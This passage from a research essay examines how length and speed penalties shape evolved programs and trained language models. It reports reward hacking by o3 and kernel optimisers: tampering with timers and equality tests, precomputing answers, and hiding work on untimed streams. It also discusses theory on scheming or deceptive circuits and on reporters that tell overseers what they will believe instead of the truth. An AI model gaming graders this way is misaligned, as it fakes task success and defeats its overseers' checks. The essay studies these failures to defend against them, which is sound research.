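In Optimize LLM Foundry, a task to speed up a training script, o3 calculated the answer in advance and saved it, so that the script appeared to run very fast.

Cheating was common on the two timed tasks, but it also occurred on the Rust task, which had no timer. METR suggests that the gap between the two sets of tasks arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

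Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR ran Optimize LLM Foundry 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. The share was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use methods the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could be chance. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans followed the user's intention, the model answered no every time.

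METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, because its training tasks probably resembled these tests. That is plausible, but METR did not observe the training, so the results can't show whether a speed reward was responsible. Rewards for passing ordinary tests could have taught the same habit. CUDA-L1 is therefore stronger evidence than o3 of what an efficiency penalty teaches, even though o3 cheated more blatantly.

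### What the fixes changed

Waiting for every stream has the clearest measured effect. After Li and colleagues fixed the timer and made other corrections, the average speed-up fell from 17.7× to 3.12×. They don't separate the effect of each change, but the timing flaw affected a third of the programs. Their published fix waits for the new streams that the grader detects, so an undetected stream might still go untimed.

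Testing with random input values can catch a program that returns a saved answer. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work. Random values won't reveal that a kernel is fast only for one input size, so Lange and colleagues also timed their kernels on sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, stayed fast.

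Running the grader in a separate process would have stopped o3 from reading the answer out of the grader's code or replacing its equality test. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) also runs each kernel inside a complete system for serving language models. It measures the delay before the first token and between later ones, and it uses separate processes for the timing and accuracy checks. Work hidden on another stream then either delays the tokens or leaves the model with wrong numbers, which lowers its accuracy. This argument from the design is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much cheating the design prevents.

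*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, gives credit for speed only when the grader can trace the measured time to the submitted kernel. This rule also denies speed credit to programs that leave the work to an existing library.

Outside reviewers found several of the most important flaws, including Sakana's memory exploit and CUDA-L1's delayed outputs, which the systems' own tests had missed. Reviewers still have to check old results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), which used Sakana's public archive for a comparison, reviewed the fastest kernels for each of 59 problems and rejected any that gamed the task or merely called PyTorch.

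Review also misses cases. METR tried two ways of finding cheating in RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looking for unusually high scores found three cases and a language-model monitor found four, but only two cases were found by both. METR also warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fixing them, as Li and colleagues did with the timer.

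### Exploits and real speed-ups in 2026

Cheating on timed kernels continued in 2026. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 235 tasks from Nvidia. They ran an automated optimiser on it and flagged 14.5% of the optimiser's submissions for reward hacking. They had already removed tasks whose ambiguous instructions the optimiser could exploit.

*Dr. Kernel* tested the released version of AutoTriton, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Triton code, and found hacking in about 10% of its programs for KernelBench's single-operation tasks. AutoTriton's reward gave 0 to any program without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel, but some programs included a marked kernel and never called it.

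These figures are lower than the 32.8% for CUDA-L1 and the rates for o3, but they don't show that exploitation has fallen, because the tasks, models and definitions of cheating all differ. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that the team behind GSO, a benchmark that tests models on speeding up real software, has seen a growing number of cases. A fair comparison would run older and newer models on the same tasks with the same grader. It would also count failed attempts to cheat, since a better grader can stop exploits from working without making models try them less often.

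SOL-ExecBench also scores kernels against a hardware speed limit. For each task, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest time the hardware would allow from the number of calculations, the amount of data and the GPU's maximum speeds. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a fixed baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. A measured time below the limit would point to a fault in the timing, the kernel or the estimate. If the reward were based on an unlimited speed-up ratio, the same result would earn a larger reward.

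Some speed-ups have survived these stricter tests. The kernels from Nvidia's optimiser had a median score of 0.732, well above the baseline. On their hardened benchmark, Lange and colleagues found kernels that ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, which calculates a network's output. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which calculates how to change the network's weights during training. These gains are far smaller than the 10- to 100-fold speed-ups that Sakana first announced, but they still matter for code that runs constantly.

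## Whether the shortest or fastest program that passes a test is the intended one

CUDA-L1 exploited a timer that missed part of the work. Theorists can rule out such flaws by assuming a bug-free grader that measures length and running time accurately, and a perfect search that always returns the shortest or the fastest program that passes every test. Even then, that program may not be the one the designer wanted, because the tests cover only some inputs. Whether it is depends partly on whether the search minimises length or time.

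### Measures of length and time

The description length of a piece of data, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min ℓ(p), over all programs p that output x

A small loop can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The length of the shortest program that prints a string x, written K(x), depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a fixed number of bits. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, so researchers usually know only upper limits, such as the size of the shortest program they have found.

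Description length ignores running time. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order is very short, but a list of 20 values has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time t(p), counted in steps:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

Doubling the running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to the program. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a penalty of 20, and so does a 15-bit program that runs for 32 steps.

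A prior assigns probabilities to possible data before anyone has observed them. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ) however long it runs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that this gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so the two programs above both first finish in phase 20. Each phase has half the weight of the one before, and within a phase shorter programs count for more. Data therefore get a high probability if a short, fast program produces them.

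*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposes a variant of the speed prior and proves that it can predict any sequence whose probabilities a reasonably fast algorithm can estimate. The paper's method of calculating the variant takes doubly exponential time, so applying a preference for fast explanations can be impractically slow.

Most of the penalties in earlier sections grow by a fixed amount with each token or step. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds 1,000 times that amount to the penalty, but adds only one bit to Levin's measure. A fixed penalty per step can therefore favor short running times much more strongly than these theoretical measures do.

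### When a lookup table beats an algorithm

A program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the answers. If each question and its answer take b bits, a table for n tests takes about n·b bits, while a general algorithm takes a fixed number of bits, A. The table is shorter when n is less than A/b.

With b = 20 and A = 2,000, the lookup table and the algorithm are equally long at 100 tests. The table below also assumes that the algorithm needs 1,000 steps per answer and that the lookup table finds an entry by repeatedly halving the list.

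| Tests | Lookup table, bits | Algorithm, bits | Lookup table, steps | Algorithm, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

A penalty on length favours the algorithm once there are more than 100 tests, but a penalty on time alone favours the lookup table in every row. If the question gives the address of the answer, a lookup takes the same number of steps however large the table is, and adding tests doesn't make the algorithm faster.

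Levin's measure gives nearly the same result as length alone. The algorithm's 1,000 steps add only about 10 bits to its penalty, so the switch still comes at about 100 tests. Even an algorithm that needed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run, would have the lower penalty above about 150 tests. A fixed penalty per step can move the switch much further. If each step adds 100 bits, the 1,000-step algorithm has the lower penalty only above about 5,000 tests.

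The shortest program that passes a test can be wrong even if it is not a lookup table. Some of the short BF programs in an earlier section passed every test without storing the answers and still failed on other inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, and there are about 2²⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 2,000 bits. To be 99% sure that none of them passes while being wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the designer needs about 138,000 random tests. This is a worst-case figure because it adds up every such program's chance of passing, so far fewer tests may be enough.

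The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. It does not rule out a program that behaves well on all such inputs and badly on a kind that testing never includes.

### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a schemer

The search can produce such a program by finding an optimiser, a program that looks for ways to achieve some aim. The optimiser might predict well during testing because the search keeps only good predictors, and later make predictions that serve its aim but harm the user. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, called such an optimiser a daemon and asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be one.

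A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. Each gate runs once per input, so the number of gates measures computation as well as size. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff's method, roughly because it allows too much computation.

He suspected that selecting only for efficient computation would avoid them. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000,000 gates to make predictions and another 50,000 to decide whether predicting well serves its aim, and the decision is yes on every test. Replacing those 50,000 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit with the same test results. The original was therefore not the smallest circuit that passes, and the smaller one can't decide to stop predicting well.

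A real circuit may not divide so neatly. Christiano pointed out that someone could scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. This rules out most of the obvious proofs, though a smaller circuit could exist even if nobody could find it efficiently. He also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity.

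The smallest circuit may also contain an optimiser because the task requires modelling one. For example, a circuit may need to model an opponent to predict their moves accurately in a series of games. An opponent who knows when the training games end can play one way until then and another way afterwards. The circuit's predictions would then fail at a time that suits the opponent, even if the circuit had no unnecessary gates.

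In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that the smallest circuit can be dangerous for a different reason. He first explains that selecting for short programs looks risky because many of them are powerful optimisers with simple aims, most simple aims differ from the designer's, and an optimiser with almost any aim may gain from passing the tests. But such a program must spend time checking whether it is still in training, so a time penalty might remove it.

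His argument against relying on this goes as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples", and assume that the smallest circuit that does well on all of them contains a learning algorithm.
2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this algorithm produces a model that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them.
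4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit produces deceptive behaviour.

The penalty applies to the circuit that does the learning. A small learning algorithm selects whichever model is easiest to find, which may not be the smallest or fastest. Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly, for a model that fails harmfully on new inputs. He accepts that the outer circuit is, in a sense, still trying to solve the problem.

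The first assumption depends on whether a lookup table or a learning algorithm is smaller. Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to be a lookup table when there are few tasks. Each new task makes the table larger, while the learning algorithm stays about the same size, so the algorithm should eventually be smaller.

Readers raised two main objections under the post. One was that the proof uses nothing specific to deception, nor the assumption that the circuit learns. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. The converse is trivial, so the proof only shows that two open questions are equivalent. The case for deception therefore depends entirely on the two assumptions.

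Another reader asked why the fastest solution would learn a policy instead of containing the right one from the start. The reader argued that if selecting for efficiency removes wasteful scheming, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger replied that a lookup table may be fast but has too many gates to be the smallest circuit. He added that a search method like gradient descent is hard to beat on a very large family of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The reader accepted that a table would fail there but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat learning. Both could be right, depending on the task.

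Hubinger suggests that penalising a better measure might make the circuit apply the same penalty to any search it runs internally. This could happen if whoever evaluates the circuit's predictions trusts models found by a penalised search more than other models, because the circuit would then score better by penalising its own search too. But this helps only if a penalised search is safe and finds models that are about as good.

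### Charging for computation so that a model reports what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a more specific use for these penalties. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera shows nothing wrong, but the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere to predict the picture.

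People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ once a plan can fool the camera. Because they tie on the training questions, even a tiny penalty determines which one training selects, much as program size breaks ties in lexicographic parsimony pressure.

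A length penalty may favour the translator only while the predictor is small enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to define a few human concepts. But those definitions refer to the predictor's model, so they may get longer as that model grows. If the simulator takes 1 billion bits and the translator takes 0.1% of the predictor's size, the translator is shorter only while the predictor is below 1 trillion bits.

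A penalty on time looks more promising because the simulator has to run inference in the human model for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor tracks 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer even a simple question.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world think in terms of objects and see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. The translator has to check every cell in an object's pattern to find the object, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator's work grows more slowly, because people's observations would be coarser if objects were larger. If so, the simulator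 is both shorter and faster once objects are large enough.

Christiano and colleagues still consider time the more promising penalty. Hard questions could make the simulator very slow, while the translator could reuse the predictor's work. But if the answer depended on an encrypted message, for example, both might fail, and the question would favor neither. They leave open whether a well-chosen set of training questions could make the translator reliably faster than the simulator.

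They also consider penalizing the reporter for the computation behind every part of the predictor it reads. Suppose a robber uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the simulator also needs the predictor to have computed whether the camera will show the rip.

In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the tampering is done, people will clearly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows either what is true or what people will believe can answer "safe" immediately, while an honest reporter has to keep computing. The penalty therefore favours a false answer, because what people will believe is settled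 before what happens to the diamond.

Comparing answers across many inputs makes cheating harder. Suppose a certain kind of plan leads to camera tampering 49% of the time and really protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of cases. People don't know that this kind of plan helps with tampering, and they consider tampering and real protection equally likely. The simulator would report each in about 25% of cases but almost never both together, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A person who noticed this pattern could penalise it.

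A dishonest reporter could learn to fake the expected pattern. It would need to find where people's beliefs are wrong, but it might do so with a model only twice the size of the human one, even if the predictor's model were a trillion times the size of the human one. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this objection conclusive and think that some consistency check might still make honest answers require much less computation than dishonest ones.

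In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for ideas that got past the counterexamples it had already published. It then found new counterexamples to the winning ideas. Several entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter could read. The robber counterexample still applies if the reporter chooses which values to read. If the designer fixes them in advance, an honest reporter may not find the fact it needs, because the predictor might store it in a different place each time.

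These counterexamples describe possible predictors, and none shows that a trained network works this way. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case they could think of, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. In the report, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

### Why the hope and the fear can both be right

An efficiency penalty can remove scheming and still lead to the wrong program, because the honest solution may take fewer steps than a scheming program but more than a shortcut. Suppose an honest solution takes 1,000 steps, a scheming program that also does the work takes 1,050, and a shortcut that passes the tests takes 50. The penalty ranks the shortcut first, the honest solution second and the scheming program last.

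A scheming program has to do the task and also decide when to misbehave and how to avoid detection, which is the best argument for expecting the shortest or fastest passing program to be the intended one. The extra work doesn't improve its test score, so a perfect search would favor an honest program under even a small penalty. In practice, the honest program's advantage could be tiny. Checking a date might be enough to tell a test from real use, and if honest programs vary by hundreds of steps, a five-step difference has little influence on training.

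In language models, a penalty per token may also fail to prevent scheming. A standard network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whatever it is computing, so the penalty discourages written scheming but not scheming inside the network. This could make the scheming harder for a monitor to see.

A penalty on length, compute or steps can favor a shortcut over the intended program if the grader accepts the shortcut and the shortcut incurs a smaller penalty. Both conditions held in the experiments with planted loopholes. The obvious remedy is better tests. Adding tests can make a lookup table too long to win under a length penalty, but it doesn't make the table slow. If only time is penalized, the tests have to include a case that the table gets wrong.

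Researchers can test some of these premises now. They could train networks on growing sets of tests, with either a size or a time penalty, and see when each network stops memorising and starts handling new inputs. They could also plant a hidden behaviour in a model, continue training with a computation penalty and check whether the behaviour disappears. A planted behaviour might be easier to remove than one that developed in training, so success would be only weak evidence that the penalty removes the latter.

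The choice of penalty matters in these experiments. The December 2022 survey *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists possible penalties on total network size, average computation per task and circuit depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A lookup table can be shallow but have an enormous number of gates, so a penalty on depth may favour it while a penalty on size rules it out.

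Hubinger's assumptions are harder to test. Researchers can find the smallest circuit for very small problems, but the search seems to become intractable long before a circuit is large enough to contain a useful learning algorithm. It therefore remains a conjecture that the smallest circuit for a rich set of tasks would learn, and a further conjecture that what it learned would be deceptive. Ordinary training doesn't search for the smallest circuit, so even a proof about smallest circuits would not show what a trained network does.

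## How learned systems differ from evolved programs

In practice, searches rarely find the shortest or fastest program that passes a test. The program they find depends on what the penalty measures, where the search starts and how it moves from one candidate to the next. Evolved programs and trained networks differ in all three, but the evidence is stronger for some differences than for others.

| Difference | Evolved programs | Trained networks | Evidence |
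|---|---|---|---|
| What the penalty measures | Usually the program's own size | Usually the tokens or steps the network uses | Follows from how the systems work |
| Starting point | Small random programs | Often a pretrained model that can already do much of the task | Experiments on each kind, no direct comparison |
| Search | Selection among variants | Weight updates that can affect many tasks | Experiments on a related method |
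| Knowledge of graders | None | Possibly a lot | Mostly inference |
| Growth without a penalty | Bloat | Useful reasoning and a bias in the training loss | Experiments on each kind, no direct comparison |

### What the penalty measures

Parsimony pressure penalises an evolved program for the number of nodes it contains, so deleting nodes lowers the penalty. In Badran and Rockett's runs without mutation, a population that had shrunk to single-leaf programs could never recover because no operation could restore the deleted parts.

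A per-token penalty doesn't remove any of a language model's weights. Training can make long reasoning unlikely, but the network may still be able to produce it. The penalised Qwen3-4B skimmed a text for spelling mistakes, but went back to checking it word by word when asked to think step by step. A model might not recover so easily after a full length collapse.

GenProg's CPU limit applied to what evolved programs did when they ran. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, the length bonus applied to the programs a network wrote, not to the network itself, so the contrast isn't strictly between evolution and learning.

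### Where the search starts

A penalty is more dangerous when the search has not yet found anything that scores better than a trivial solution. On 6-parity, small random trees do no better than a single leaf, so a size penalty favours the leaf from the first generation. A pretrained model often starts with a much better score than a trivial solution. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on mathematics before any reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the question.

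But the same model solved none of them with the template used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which the reasoning and the answer go in marked sections. A capable model can therefore start training with a score near zero. Almost every group of attempts would then be all wrong, and under GRPO a length penalty on wrong answers would provide nearly all of the training signal. Liu and colleagues used no length penalty, so this is a prediction. It suggests that designers should wait to add a length penalty until the model gets some answers right in the training format.

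AlphaDev's random-search baseline is the best evidence that the starting point matters. With a combined penalty for errors and length, the search failed when it started from an empty program but succeeded when it started from a nearly optimal one.

A learned system can also start from scratch. Abolafia and colleagues were surprised that their network learned even though it started with random weights and an empty list of programs. They suggest it worked because random search can find BF programs that earn some reward. On one task, random search alone found programs that passed the training tests in all 25 runs.

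### Selection and gradient updates

Researchers can test part of the effect of the search method by training the same language model in two ways. One is GRPO. The other is evolution strategies, or ES, which works on the network's weights:

1. Make N copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy.
3. Move the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below it.

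In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ is the weights, εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, and α sets the size of the step.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used both methods to make Qwen2.5-7B's answers shorter. The reward was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where len counts characters, y is the model's answer and s is the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", s was "Red". The reward never checked whether the answer was right, so "Red", "Cat" and "###" would all get the top score.

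GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when Qiu and colleagues used little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. ES earned similar rewards without such a penalty and produced no such nonsense. It also changed the model's output probabilities less. At rewards of about 0.88, the KL divergence, which measures that change, was 0.27 for ES and 1.38 for GRPO with the largest penalty in the comparison.

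Under this reward, nonsense of the right length scores the same as a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows which of several equally rewarded solutions each method reached, but not whether ES would avoid an exploit that scores higher than a legitimate solution, such as the second stream in CUDA-L1.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so it has many chances to produce a bad symbol. ES also favours weights whose neighbours score well, so an exploit that disappears after a small change to the weights gains little. They say their account still needs direct evidence. If it is right, ES should offer less protection against exploits that survive small changes to the weights.

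Qiu and colleagues reported that on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, ES improved accuracy by 36 percentage points on average and GRPO by 21. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used their ES code with another version of GRPO and found that the two methods scored within three or four points of each other. The original gap might partly reflect a weak GRPO baseline, which might also explain part of the result on short answers.

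Evolution strategies (ES) are also a poor substitute for genetic programming. The average ES update follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward, no perturbed copy of the network survives into the next round, and the network's size is fixed.

Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO differ in how much variety they preserve. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation and rewarded correct answers, with no length penalty. GRPO improved the accuracy of single attempts more. But after training on grade-school problems, GRPO models were less likely than the original models to get at least one of 16 attempts right, and at least one of 32, in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES improved all three measures on average.

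Variety can make a population more likely to solve a problem at least once. If one copy of a model solves a problem 20% of the time and another solves it 80% of the time, one attempt from each has an 84% chance of including a correct answer. Two attempts from a single model that succeeds half the time have a 75% chance. The same arithmetic applies to anything the grader accepts, so a varied population may also be more likely to find a loophole. GRPO might find fewer loopholes but settle on one faster. Ba and colleagues did not test this.

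Shortcuts can spread to other tasks because a network uses the same weights for all of them. Changing an evolved sorting program does not affect a separately evolved parity program. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, took shortcuts in spelling and refactoring after receiving a length penalty only on mathematics.

Not every change carries over, however. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, the write-up of those experiments, reports that training with the penalty made the model write "wait" less often per token on mathematics. On multiple-choice questions where the models followed a planted hint, they used the word about equally often whether or not they were trained with the penalty.

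ES also changes shared weights, so it could spread shortcuts too. Researchers disagree about how much it damages abilities outside the training task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that ES causes more forgetting than GRPO in small models. The original researchers attributed the forgetting to larger and more widespread weight changes. Ba and colleagues found that most of those changes had little effect, and that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings. They think overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier result.

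### What a language model may know about graders

Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has no foresight, but their collection still contains many exploits. They sort the 32 anecdotes into four groups, including one in which the fitness function rewarded something the researchers hadn't intended and another in which evolution exploited previously unknown bugs. Evolution can exploit a bug without foresight because selection favors any variant that happens to benefit from it.

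Prior knowledge can make such variants much more common. The chance that 20 random BF commands match a particular sequence is about one in 10¹⁸, so evolution is unlikely to find a long exploit unless shorter versions of it also survive. But if a language model writes an exploit in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing one, and GRPO can then reinforce it.

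OpenAI's o3 tampered with the timer and the equality test in METR's tasks, which suggests that it knew how programmers write graders. This is the best evidence that models have such knowledge, but o3 could have learned these tricks from either ordinary text or reinforcement learning.

A more direct test would plant the same loophole in a standard grader and in one written in an invented language, then compare how quickly a model exploits it in each. If knowledge from pretraining matters, the model should exploit it faster in the standard grader.

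A language model's prior knowledge probably also makes loopholes harder to close. After researchers fix a bug that an evolved population relied on, the search has to find another by chance, whereas a language model may already have learned several alternatives.

### Why length grows without a penalty

Most of the code that bloat adds to evolved programs does nothing. Reasoning traces also grow during training, but some of the extra text helps the model reach the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that another part of the growth comes from the way GRPO averages its updates.

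GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, which favours short correct answers but also long wrong ones. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token in the longer answer only a tenth as strongly.

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops the averaging over each answer's tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness only. Under both methods, output grew longer as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, it kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, also averaged over each answer's tokens, although PPO's formula doesn't include that step.

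Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than a model trained only on right ones, as expected from the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO, a related method that works with the probability of the whole answer.

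*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also explains why the bias can either shorten or lengthen outputs. Outputs shrink when most answers are right, because the preference for short correct answers dominates, and grow when most are wrong. Arora and Zanette saw outputs shorten without a length penalty, which fits this pattern because their model was already accurate.

Soule, Foster and Dickinson needed a penalty to keep program size bounded. In a language model, correcting a bias in the training loss can remove some of the useless growth in response length without a penalty. It makes sense to correct the loss first, because a penalty large enough to offset the bias also discourages useful reasoning.

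### A shared bias towards simple solutions

Evolution and neural network training may both favour simple solutions even when the reward ignores size. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied systems that turn an input into an output, such as a genetic sequence that folds into a shape. They chose inputs at random and measured how often each output appeared. The probability of an output x stayed below a limit of roughly

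2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

where a and b are constants for the system. K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's description length, usually based on how far a compression method can shrink it. If a is 1, the limit for an output of 20 bits is about a thousandth of the limit for one of 10 bits.

Someone hitting keys at random is far more likely to type a short program that prints 1,000 alternating digits than to type all 1,000 digits correctly. In simulations of RNA strands 55 units long, half of all sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. Dingle and colleagues found a similar bias in models of a biological clock, plant growth and financial trading.

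Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, tested whether this bias affects evolution. In their simulation, square tiles joined to form larger shapes, and every shape made of 16 tiles had the same fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the outcomes. Selection couldn't have favoured them, so they must have been common because mutation produced them more often.

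Johnston and colleagues found a similar preference for symmetry in 34,287 real protein complexes. They call their tile model highly simplified and say its close numerical match with the proteins is probably partly luck.

For a neural network, the input is the set of weights and the output is the function the network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that networks meet the conditions for this bias, such as having many different sets of weights that compute the same function. That alone doesn't show which functions training produces. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues, which found that functions common among networks with random weights appeared with similar probability after gradient training.

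The theory's formula gives only an upper limit on how common an output is, so a simple output can still be rare. The theory also applies only if the system's rules are simple. When Dingle and colleagues used a table of random numbers as the rule, a few outputs were again very common, but they were not especially simple. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) acknowledges that researchers still can't say exactly which systems will show the bias. The evidence about random weights may have little bearing on a length penalty on a pretrained language model, whose weights are far from random.

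A long program can have simple behaviour. For example, a tree with 1,000 nodes may compute something very simple if 990 of them do nothing, so bloat is compatible with a bias towards simple behaviour.

A simple solution can also be wrong. A program that always gives the same output, such as the GenProg program that returned an empty list, is about as simple as possible. If searches already tend towards such programs, a length penalty strengthens that tendency. This is an inference, since none of these studies of simplicity bias included an efficiency penalty.

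### When a language model proposes the mutations

Some systems combine evolution with a language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. It scores each new version automatically and includes good earlier versions in later prompts.

Such a hybrid has features of both learned systems and evolved programs. As in genetic programming, the designer can penalise the program's size or running time, and selection determines which versions survive. But a model trained on a great deal of code proposes the changes, so they are far from random, and the search often starts with a working program.

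Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer worked in a similar way, and its memory exploit shows that selection can produce specification gaming even when the language model's weights never change. In such a system, the exploit exists only in the stored programs and prompts, which developers can delete. CUDA-L1 also put earlier programs in its prompts, but it trained the model on the results, so deleting the programs would probably have left the tendency to game the specification in the weights.

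### What a fair experiment would hold equal

A fair comparison of evolved and learned systems would use the same task, tests and penalty, and let each method try the same number of programs. None of the studies described so far did all of this. The table shows the three that came closest.

| Study | Methods | Length in the reward | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolafia and colleagues | Genetic algorithm and a network with random starting weights | No, all programs had 100 characters | Up to 20 million programs each |
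| Qiu and colleagues, short answers | ES and GRPO | Yes, but with no check for correctness | 1,000 iterations each |
| Ba and colleagues | ES and GRPO | No | Same computation |

Only Abolafia and colleagues compared a network with evolved programs, using the same tasks and tests for both. Tuning was less equal, with grids of 125 combinations of settings for the genetic algorithm and 60 for priority queue training. A limit on the number of programs also doesn't account for the compute used to train the network.

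The same penalty formula can create different pressure to be short in a genetic algorithm than in policy gradient training. The genetic algorithm chose parents with probability proportional to fitness. With the length bonus, a perfect 13-character program would score 1.87 and an empty one 1, so the perfect program would become a parent 1.87 times as often. Without the constant 1 in the formula, the scores would be 0.87 and 0, and the empty program would never become a parent. The constant makes almost no difference to policy gradient training, because that method subtracts the average reward. An experiment should therefore try a range of penalties with each method, or have the genetic algorithm choose parents by rank.

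Two of the BF tasks would suit such an experiment, because the length bonus favours the general program in cascade and the overfitted one in shift-right. Running both tasks with the original weak tests would show how often each method finds the shorter program when it is general and when it is overfitted.

The experiment could compare four systems:

- a genetic algorithm that can change a program's length
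- a network with random starting weights
- a pretrained language model that proposes mutations but receives no training
- the same language model trained on the reward

Comparing the genetic algorithm with the random network would show the effect of the search method, and comparing the two language models would show what training adds to selection. Comparing the random network with the trained language model would show the combined effect of a better start and prior knowledge. A pretrained model has probably seen BF, so researchers could separate these two effects by repeating the experiment in an invented programming language.

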